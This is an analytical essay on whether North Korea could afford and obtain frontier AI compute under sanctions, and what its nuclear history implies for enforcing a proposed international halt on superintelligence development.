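In 2023 North Korean hackers stole about $661 million in cryptocurrency, by Chainalysis's count. That was more than Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent that year on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, puts Anthropic's compute bill at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the later rate, the $6.36 billion Binance haul would cover about eight weeks of Anthropic's compute.

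A bomb design that worked in 1945 would still work today, so North Korea could spend decades working toward one on a small budget. But a state that wants frontier AI has to catch up with companies whose spending multiplies every year.

### From one training run to a year's spending

In a training run, thousands of chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months to produce a model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to put the cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. This counts only the electricity and the wear on the chips during the run, and a newcomer would first have to buy the chips.

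Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and the computing to serve their customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

A large data centre costs nearly as much. Epoch AI estimates that one with a gigawatt of server capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

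The table sets North Korea's money beside these costs.

| North Korean money | $ billion | Days of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending | Share of a one-gigawatt data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spendable proceeds of the Binance theft (middle range) | 1.25–2.0 | 9–15 | 3–5% |
| The whole Binance theft | 6.36 | 46 | 17% |
| All crypto thefts since 2017 (TRM Labs) | 12.8 | 93 | 34% |
| All foreign income, 2022 to 2025 (Bloomberg Economics) | Up to 22 | 161 | 58% |

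North Korea could not have paid for one of these data centres even if it had spent nothing on food, fuel or missiles for four years.

American companies don't pay for frontier AI out of income alone. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. A state under financial sanctions has no lenders or investors like theirs and would have to pay in advance, from an income that depends on a few large thefts. Being shut out of world finance would therefore matter much more for frontier AI than it did for the nuclear programme.

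### A worked example

A single training run looks affordable by comparison, at least for a buyer who could get the chips. The calculation is for a hypothetical state that could buy American AI servers at the ordinary price but had to build all the supporting infrastructure, and it requires four assumptions.

1. Each chip costs $82,000 in full. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an analysis by the broker Bernstein, which puts a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at $5.9 million. Computing hardware makes up $3.4 million of this, and the building, power and cooling make up the rest.
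2. Each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, its rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.
3. The chips achieve 40% of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.
4. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and nothing serious breaks.

The first budget is $2.4 billion, the value of the bitcoin and ether that TRM Labs found the Binance hackers holding the day after the theft.

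- Chips: $2.4 billion ÷ $82,000 = about 29,300
- Training compute: 29,300 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The second budget is everything the hackers took, as if nobody had frozen any of it.

- Chips: $6.36 billion ÷ $82,000 = about 77,600
- Training compute: 77,600 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 6.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The smaller budget would pay for half that number, and the larger one for a third more than the full run. The $1.25 billion to $2.0 billion that North Korea may really be able to spend would buy between a quarter and two-fifths of the run.

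However, Grok 4 is a poor guide to the frontier in December 2026 because developers now publish little about their training runs. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest runs would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the two budgets would cover 5% and 13% of one such run. Under the same assumptions, a full run would require about 580,000 chips and cost about $47 billion, more than one and a half times North Korea's GDP.

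The results change a good deal with the assumptions, though not enough to close that gap:

- Nvidia itself has put a gigawatt of capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, compared with Bernstein's $35 billion. At Nvidia's prices the buyer would get 30% to 42% less compute. Bernstein thinks Nvidia had later and dearer chips in mind.
- If soldiers and state factories provided the building, power and cooling for nothing, each chip would cost $47,000 and the same budget would buy 1.7 times as many. This is generous, since North Korea would probably have to import some of the cooling and electrical equipment.
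- A smuggler who charged double for the hardware would cut the number of chips by more than a third.
- A run of nine months would yield 2.7 times as much compute as one of 100 days. Epoch AI thinks that longer runs than this are not worthwhile.
- The GB200 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, and later ones should do more for the money.

Renting chips would change the answer more than any of these. Nvidia's B300, a slightly newer chip, cost $7.19 an hour to rent in November 2026, according to an index cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Epoch AI prices a run at rental rates by dividing its total operations by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. If a B300 is as fast as a GB200, it performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at 40% utilisation. A run the size of Grok 4's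 would then need 139 million chip-hours, which would cost about $1.0 billion.

North Korea might be able to pay that. For $2.4 billion, it could rent nearly five times as much training compute as it could buy, because it would pay for only 100 days of each chip's use rather than the chip's whole life. But it would need a provider willing to rent to it, just as it needs a bank willing to accept its deposits.

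### Why chips are harder to get than centrifuges

North Korea could not copy an AI chip the way it copied Pakistan's centrifuges. The chip's smallest features are a few billionths of a metre across, and making them requires equipment that even China has not managed to reproduce.

Only a few companies can supply the parts. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The chips' fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63% of the chips' component costs. All these companies are in countries that enforce export controls, which makes AI chips much easier to control than the ordinary electronics in North Korea's missiles.

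The $2.4 billion order would also fill about 400 racks, each weighing about 1.4 tonnes, rather than a few crates of parts. The buyer would have to keep them all running at one site or a few connected sites, and investigators could look for the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

UN and US rules both forbid the sale. The Security Council's 2017 ban on machinery exports to North Korea covers the customs categories that include computers, and American export controls apply to the chips wherever they are. A January 2026 US chip rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires companies applying for certain export licences to list any remote users in North Korea and seven other places, including China, Russia and Iran.

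### How a richer buyer gets around the controls

China shows that a determined buyer can still obtain many advanced AI chips despite export restrictions. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

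By those numbers, smuggling 29,300 chips is possible, though most of the chips that reached China in 2024 were older and slower than a GB200. But a smuggler who supplies China can hide chips among the purchases of a vast legal electronics industry. North Korea has no such industry, and its order would be 15 times the value of the Hao Global shipments. It would probably have to buy through Chinese brokers, who could sell the same chips to Chinese companies at less risk.

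Chinese developers have also rented chips in other countries, which was usually legal. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers. The US Commerce Department has now restricted this. Its export control bureau says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

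The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or North Korea. The law firm adds that the requirement still applies after the first sale, so an owner who later starts serving such a customer needs a licence too. Data centres that already served these customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence for the chips whoever their customers are, because the department considers those countries likely routes for diversion.

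The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. It is also about 300 GB200s, or 1% of the chips in the $2.4 billion example. In 100 days, either set of chips could do about an eighth of the computation usually estimated for training GPT-4, so the rule applies to anyone attempting a frontier run but not to small customers.

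The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but the new restrictions could push this into 2027. These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and part of Z.AI's delay is due to American developers making their models harder to copy. Still, the reports suggest that a well-funded Chinese developer that lost access to chips would keep releasing models, each delayed by months.

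The new rule changes less for North Korea, which was already under a near-total American embargo. A cloud company that knowingly rented it chips would have broken the law even before November. North Koreans would have to rent under false names, and the IT workers already have many. A few rented servers might escape notice, but a Grok-sized order would come to $1 billion in 100 days. Few customers in the world spend that much, so a provider would want to know who the buyer was.

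### Electricity, engineers and connections

South Korea's statistics agency estimates that North Korea generates about 25 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 4% of South Korea's output. In its cost model for a one-gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI assumes that the servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average and that cooling and other equipment add 14%.

- 1 gigawatt × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year

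One such data centre would therefore take 28% of North Korea's electricity. The clusters in the worked example are much smaller. At Bernstein's cost per gigawatt, $2.4 billion pays for about 69 megawatts, or 2.4% of the country's average output, and $6.36 billion pays for 182 megawatts, or 6.4%. A government that puts weapons first could make that much electricity available.

The smaller AI cluster would still be an unusual load. The 4,600 centrifuges in the second Yongbyon plant might provide 18,400 SWU a year. At 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, about twice what modern commercial plants use, they would draw about 0.2 megawatts on average, and the cluster would need over 300 times as much. It would also need a steady supply, but North Korea has frequent blackouts and gets about half of its electricity from dams, which produce less in winter and in dry years. Running the cluster on diesel generators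 for 100 days would burn around 240,000 barrels, nearly half of the refined oil that the Security Council lets North Korea import in a year. North Korea has been importing more than its quota, but it would have to import even more or divert fuel from other uses.

Finding engineers is a smaller problem than it looks from the outside, because North Korea already trains good programmers. But those programmers probably lack practice in keeping tens of thousands of chips working on one calculation for months. People learn this by doing it, and few have done it outside a handful of American and Chinese companies.

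Cheap labour would also save less than it did on the bomb, because the largest cost in frontier AI is compute, which comes from abroad. Compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, so paying its staff nothing would have saved the company at most 30%.

Poor internet connections alone would not stop a training run, because the text for training a large model fits on a few disks that a traveller could carry. Isolation would do more harm later, when chips fail and the supplier will not replace them, or when engineers need help they cannot openly ask for.

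### What North Korea has built so far

38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces the country's AI research back to at least 1998 and Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go. The best recent evidence comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy, the Seoul think tank that also produced Lim's estimates of the Russian arms trade. Its researchers analysed publications from North Korean universities and concluded that the country probably has working systems for recognising faces, synthesising and analysing voices, and tracking objects in video. According to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), most of the hardware either dates from 2016 to 2018 or consists of smuggled second-hand chips.

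These systems are useful for surveillance, fraud and weapons, but they need very little compute by current standards. A researcher can train a good face-recognition model on a few chips. The INSS findings show that competent people are making the most of old equipment and that some smuggling works. They show no sign that North Korea has anywhere near the 29,300 new chips in the worked example.

In November 2026 state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom at an exhibition in Pyongyang. Researchers at Kim Il Sung University built it with a local software company, according to The News International's *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*, writes that the interface closely resembles ChatGPT's and carries a warning to ask only about science and technology and to avoid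 "uncultured questions". A working chatbot is weak evidence that its makers can train a large model, because they could have adapted a published one.

North Korea has looked for help abroad, although Security Council Resolution 2321 prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with the country (38 North, *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2024). In October 2026 the education chiefs of Russia and North Korea agreed to expand their exchanges in AI, according to *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026). Russia could teach North Korean students a good deal, but it is less able to supply them with chips because the same export controls have applied to Russia since 2022.

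### Reaching last year's level

North Korea can get an AI model without training one. Several developers, most of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. These models are free to download and have usually been months behind the best closed ones.

North Korea could also afford to run a large AI model. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.AI's GLM-5.4, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. A server with eight GB200-class chips has about twice that much. At $82,000 a chip, the server would cost about $656,000, less than the six North Koreans working for First Financial in Russia have brought in since 2025.

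A state could also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch, and The Business Times describes it as one reason Chinese developers could compete at much lower cost. But distillation requires continued access to the stronger model. One of the newspaper's sources says better safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5. North Koreans could open accounts under false identities, but they would have to keep replacing any that the stronger model's developer closed.

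The weights of a closed model would be a bigger prize. Even a model with three trillion parameters would fit on a single large disk at one byte per parameter. North Korean hackers have repeatedly broken into companies with strong reasons to guard their systems, including Binance. There is no public evidence that they have stolen a leading developer's weights, though a successful thief might keep the theft secret. A stolen model would be frontier AI on the day of the theft, but it would not come with the data, methods or chips needed to train its successor. The thief would therefore fall behind again within months unless it could repeat the theft.

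Training also becomes cheaper as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Applying this to Grok 4:

- July 2025 to December 2026 is 17 months, or about 2.1 halvings.
- 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2^2.1 = about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The low end of the Binance money, $1.25 billion, would buy slightly more than that. So if North Korea could get the chips and its engineers knew the best current methods, it could afford to train a model roughly as good as the best of mid-2025. Learning those methods would be hard, because the leading American companies no longer publish most of what they learn. And spending over a billion dollars this way would make little sense when equally good models are available to download.

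Nobody can get past the frontier by downloading, distilling or stealing models, because somebody else has to build the originals first. Going further requires experiments as well as one successful training run, and developers spend billions on those experiments each year.

Chips also limit what a state can do with a model it already has. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once. A country with a few smuggled servers could run only a tiny fraction of that. This would severely limit its ability to automate research or an economy, but would matter much less for writing malware or passing job interviews.

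North Korea has shown most interest in the latter uses. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes its adoption of AI as fitting an old preference for tools whose effect is large relative to their cost. Building a frontier model would have a small effect relative to its cost, at least while other people's models are good enough for theft and fraud.

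### A richer state under the same sanctions

North Korea's poverty makes it easy to overestimate the effect of sanctions alone. The table shows what a one-gigawatt data centre would mean for three countries under American chip controls, using rough 2024 figures for Russia and China.

| Country | GDP ($ billion) | $38 billion as a share of GDP | Electricity a year (billion kWh) | 7.1 billion kWh as a share of electricity |
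| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | 29 | 131% | 25 | 28% |
| Russia | 2,200 | 1.7% | 1,200 | 0.6% |
| China | 18,700 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 0.07% |

Russia is under heavy financial sanctions but could still pay for such a data centre out of its military budget, without stealing the money. It also has cheap gas, spare land and many good mathematicians. Cutting such a country off from foreign banks would make each purchase slower and more expensive, as it did for North Korean trading companies, but a buyer with $38 billion to spend could afford high commissions. The obstacle would be getting the chips, because no broker could deliver half a million of them unnoticed.

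China has more money and electricity than North Korea, and its own chip industry, but it is still far behind in computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Money could explain part of that gap. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have less to spend and fewer customers to serve. But the Chinese government could easily make up the difference if it thought cash was the problem. Chinese developers have kept renting chips abroad and buying them from smugglers, at some legal and commercial risk. They would have little reason to do so if they could get enough good chips at home.

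## Whether North Korea is a good guide to sanctions in an AI halt agreement

The United States uses chip controls mainly to slow China's progress in AI. Some researchers want the two countries to apply such controls together, to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Several proposals for a halt agreement of this kind would use economic sanctions against states that refused to join, cheated or left. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them, and built an arsenal despite sanctions. But it is an unusual case, and the threat of sanctions has probably kept several other countries from starting nuclear programmes. Even that success rate may be too low for an agreement that must not fail even once.

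### What the proposals would do about a state that refuses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published a full draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025. They would also put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under inspection and ban research that makes training much more efficient. The halt might last for decades.

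The coalition would respond to a country outside the agreement in three steps:

1. Members would keep AI chips and chip-making equipment from reaching it.
2. If it still worked towards superintelligence, they would try diplomacy, then trade restrictions, limits on its assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. As a last resort they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on the project, seizing its chips and military strikes on its hardware.

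The plan does not depend on sanctions working, because members could go straight to Protective Actions in an emergency. In explaining the rules for leaving, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It would still face Protective Actions if it later tried to build superintelligence.

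*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has similar enforcement terms. It credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and that North Korea did so after leaving. It considers a single superintelligence built outside the AI treaty to be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

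*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats of sabotage instead. If a country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could hack the project or, if that failed, attack its data centres. No country would try, because each would expect this response. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It could work without a treaty, and sanctions play little part in it.

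Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect little need for enforcement of any kind. They argue that a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the country that won. Each great power would therefore prefer that nobody built it, and would build only out of fear that a rival was doing so. They illustrate this with a simple game. If two states both hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p:

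- Holding back is worth 10p.
- Building is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1.

Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections would be good enough.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such an agreement might end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, that some weaker states stay out, and that the signatories pressure them to join. A signatory could leave with four months' notice, a third of the notice MIRI proposes. Finke chose this period with a problem like North Korea in mind, in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a very large training run and starts constructing the buildings for it. The signatories would need to be free to respond before the outsider finished.

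### A regime that accepts the cost

Anyone designing a halt has to assume that some government will be as stubborn as North Korea's. Kim Jong Un seems to have shielded the weapons programme from the trade bans, and the state gained new income from theft and arms sales to Russia. A violator with a larger economy could withstand sanctions more easily.

Early warning did not prevent North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. American officials concluded around 1989, 17 years before its first test, that it was seeking them (Narang and Miller, 2018, *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*). In 1993 and 1994 the United States sought support for UN sanctions, but China opposed them, fearing that North Korea's government would collapse and refugees would cross the border. The American defence secretary, William Perry, publicly raised the possibility of a military strike. It was a deal promising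 North Korea fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations that froze its plutonium programme for eight years.

Force is also hardest to use against this kind of country. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul long before the country had nuclear weapons, and an attack now would risk nuclear war. Sabotage may not be much easier. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea but failed because it could not reach the machines that ran the programme.

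The world has so far survived these failures. North Korea has about 60 warheads and has not used one, presumably because its enemies could retaliate. Scher and colleagues expect no second chance with superintelligence and write that a breakout by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right, a policy that stopped every country but one would still fail.

### The countries that never started

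Miller, who co-wrote the paper on North Korea, had given a more hopeful account of sanctions four years earlier. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that their main successes are hard to see because they are nuclear programmes that never began. In the 1970s Congress passed laws that required penalties for countries seeking nuclear weapons, which made the threat of sanctions believable. Governments that depended on American trade, aid or military protection then had a strong reason not to start. Those that went ahead had little to lose, so they were also unlikely to give in once sanctions were imposed.

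A made-up example shows how much this selection effect can distort the record. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters the 15 that depend on the United States. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of one in five, or 20%, but the policy as a whole stopped 16 of the 20 governments, or 80%.

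To test the argument, Miller analysed worldwide country data from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. Sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way. But from the late 1970s, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a nuclear programme.

The numbers fit this pattern. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so in the decades that followed, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University (2014). But sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases (14%) once a programme had begun, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in a set of reviews of Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

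The governments that gave in after starting had mostly underestimated the risk of sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws, and Iraq and Iran faced sanctions from more countries than they had probably expected. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, concludes that a believable threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the danger. North Korea met neither condition, because the United States had embargoed it since the Korean War. It had no American trade or protection to lose, and no reason to be surprised by sanctions.

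Other changes in the same period may explain part of the decline. The NPT came into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Miller found the same pattern after accounting for which countries had joined the NPT. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty could have changed how all countries behaved, including those outside it, by making sanctions easier to justify. There is good evidence that the threat of sanctions deterred some countries, but it does not show how many.

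Miller studied only nuclear weapons, so applying this to AI is an inference. Many of the countries rich enough to attempt frontier AI, such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Gulf states, depend on the United States for protection, trade or chips. The threat of losing these should deter them more than it deterred North Korea. The governments least likely to be deterred are those already under heavy sanctions, but they also have some of the worst access to AI chips. A halt agreement could therefore use the threat of sanctions to deter the first group and restrictions on chips to limit the second. China is the exception because it has a large economy and makes its own chips, so the plan would probably fail unless China joined.

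### Iran and the need for a way out

Iran was far more exposed to sanctions than North Korea because it relied on oil exports. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions imposed by many countries. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying.

This weakened both the deal and future threats. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that a threat deters only if a government believes it can escape punishment by complying. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped overthrow its leader. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and has since gone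 to war with it.

The MIRI draft would reward countries for complying, because members could keep running AI chips under supervision while outsiders would get none. But a government that had seen what happened to Iraq, Libya and Iran might doubt that the United States would keep such a promise for decades. Miller suggests Congress should have a say in any deal, so that a new president is less likely to abandon it. The same would apply to an AI agreement, and China's partners would want similar assurances from Beijing.

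### Whether China and Russia would enforce it

None of the proposals compares its plan with the North Korean case in detail, so conclusions about a future agreement are largely inference. The most important difference is China's role. China feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. Under the MIRI plan, China would be a founder with a veto. If its leaders believed that superintelligence could kill them, they would have a much stronger reason to enforce the rules than they had with North Korea.

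Rivals have cooperated in this way before. In the reviews of Miller's book, Andrew Coe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons. If either had let its allies have the bomb, the other would have done the same, and both would have lost influence. A committee that advised President Johnson in the 1960s concluded that American efforts would work only with Soviet help. The cooperation Coe describes is the best precedent for joint enforcement by the United States and China, because it didn't require the two rivals to trust or like each other.

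However, signing an agreement is easier than enforcing it for decades. China voted for the UN sanctions on North Korea but soon relaxed its enforcement. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan over its nuclear programme in the late 1970s, then gave the issue less priority because it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A halt agreement would face the same pressure whenever a violator was useful to one of its enforcers.

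Russia is a weaker point in the proposals. It would have no seat on MIRI's initial council, and it is not among the signatories Finke assumes. Russia could give an AI violator much of the help it has given North Korea, by supplying fuel, paying for goods and blocking action at the UN. It could help much less with chips, which it also struggles to obtain. The book's draft treaty gives Russia a permanent seat on a 15-member council that would decide most matters by majority, so Russia alone could not block sanctions there, though it can in the Security Council. MIRI's council would act only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a joint call for sanctions against a friendly country. Any member could still impose its own sanctions or take Protective Actions.

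### How many violators the world could tolerate

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most supporters of the NPT still consider it a success. A halt agreement would need a stricter standard for success if one violator could cause a catastrophe. Suppose some number of countries can attempt superintelligence, and the threat of sanctions deters each of them independently with the same probability. The table gives the chance that none of them tries.

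| Countries able to try | 90% chance of deterring each | 99% chance of deterring each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

Deterring 90% of 20 countries from building nuclear weapons would leave two new nuclear powers on average, which many governments would regard as a good result. The same rate would almost certainly fail to hold every country to an AI halt. The chance of a catastrophe is lower than the table suggests, because a country that tries may not succeed. Chip controls reduce the number of countries that can try and make failure more likely for those that do.

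A violator might also break up the agreement without finishing its project. Finke thinks a likely reason for signatories to withdraw would be that a non-signatory had a realistic chance of overtaking them. Nuclear powers did not have this problem with North Korea, because its few warheads did not threaten to make theirs useless. No country followed it out of the NPT.

### Whether success would benefit the violator

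North Korea gained from building nuclear weapons, because they make an invasion much less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would gain from superintelligence, because its builders could not control it and would die with everyone else. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies their book, they give the example of North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not fired them at its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

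The North Korean example is weaker than it looks. Kim's government could survive building a nuclear weapon, though using one would be close to suicide. The authors think that building superintelligence would itself be fatal, but a leader might not believe this until too late. They accept that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that the signatories might then have to use force.

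Reassurance also stops working in Katzke and Futerman's game under the same conditions. Suppose a government trusts its engineers to control the AI, and so values being the only builder at 12 points instead of 2. If p is the probability that its rivals hold back, building is worth 12p + (1 − p) = 11p + 1, which is always more than the 10p it gets from holding back. This government would build even if it were certain that everyone else was holding back, so inspections of its rivals would not persuade it to stop. Only the fear of punishment or a lack of chips would stop it.

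Isolated governments may be especially prone to think this way. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, if the owner could control it. A government that fears invasion would want that advantage. The claim that a violator gains nothing may be true of the final step to superintelligence, but a violator could profit from each step before it. A model that is better at hacking, for example, would help North Korea steal more, even if it were nowhere near superintelligence.

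### How visible the work would be

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be much easier to see than North Korea's enrichment plants, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could find. This is true of the largest projects today. A training run at the current frontier would need about 580,000 chips and 1.4 gigawatts of power, under the assumptions used earlier to estimate its price.

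A run just large enough to reach MIRI's limit would be far smaller:

- Chips: 10²⁴ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million) = about 116
- Cost: 116 × $82,000 = $9.5 million

North Korea could easily pay for this. The chips would fit in two racks and use roughly as much electricity as the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Such a run would probably produce a weaker model than the best ones already available to download, so a single breach would not be a disaster. But a country could break the rules this way without building anything visible from a satellite.

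The danger from small clusters would grow if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a result that takes 5 × 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little under eight years. They would therefore ban research as well as large training runs. They would check the research ban partly through whistleblower protections and interviews with researchers, but neither would work well in a country as closed as North Korea. North Korea has few AI researchers who could improve training methods without outside help, so the greater risk is that it would use methods leaked or stolen from elsewhere.

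Spotting a large project would help only if other countries could act in time. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. A country that already had the chips could therefore finish a 100-day training run within about eight months of starting construction, which is less time than the UN's trade bans took to have their full effect on North Korea. Sanctions imposed after the project was spotted would probably come too late. The threat of sanctions would have to deter the country before it acquired the chips, and if that failed, the coalition's remaining options would be sabotage or force.
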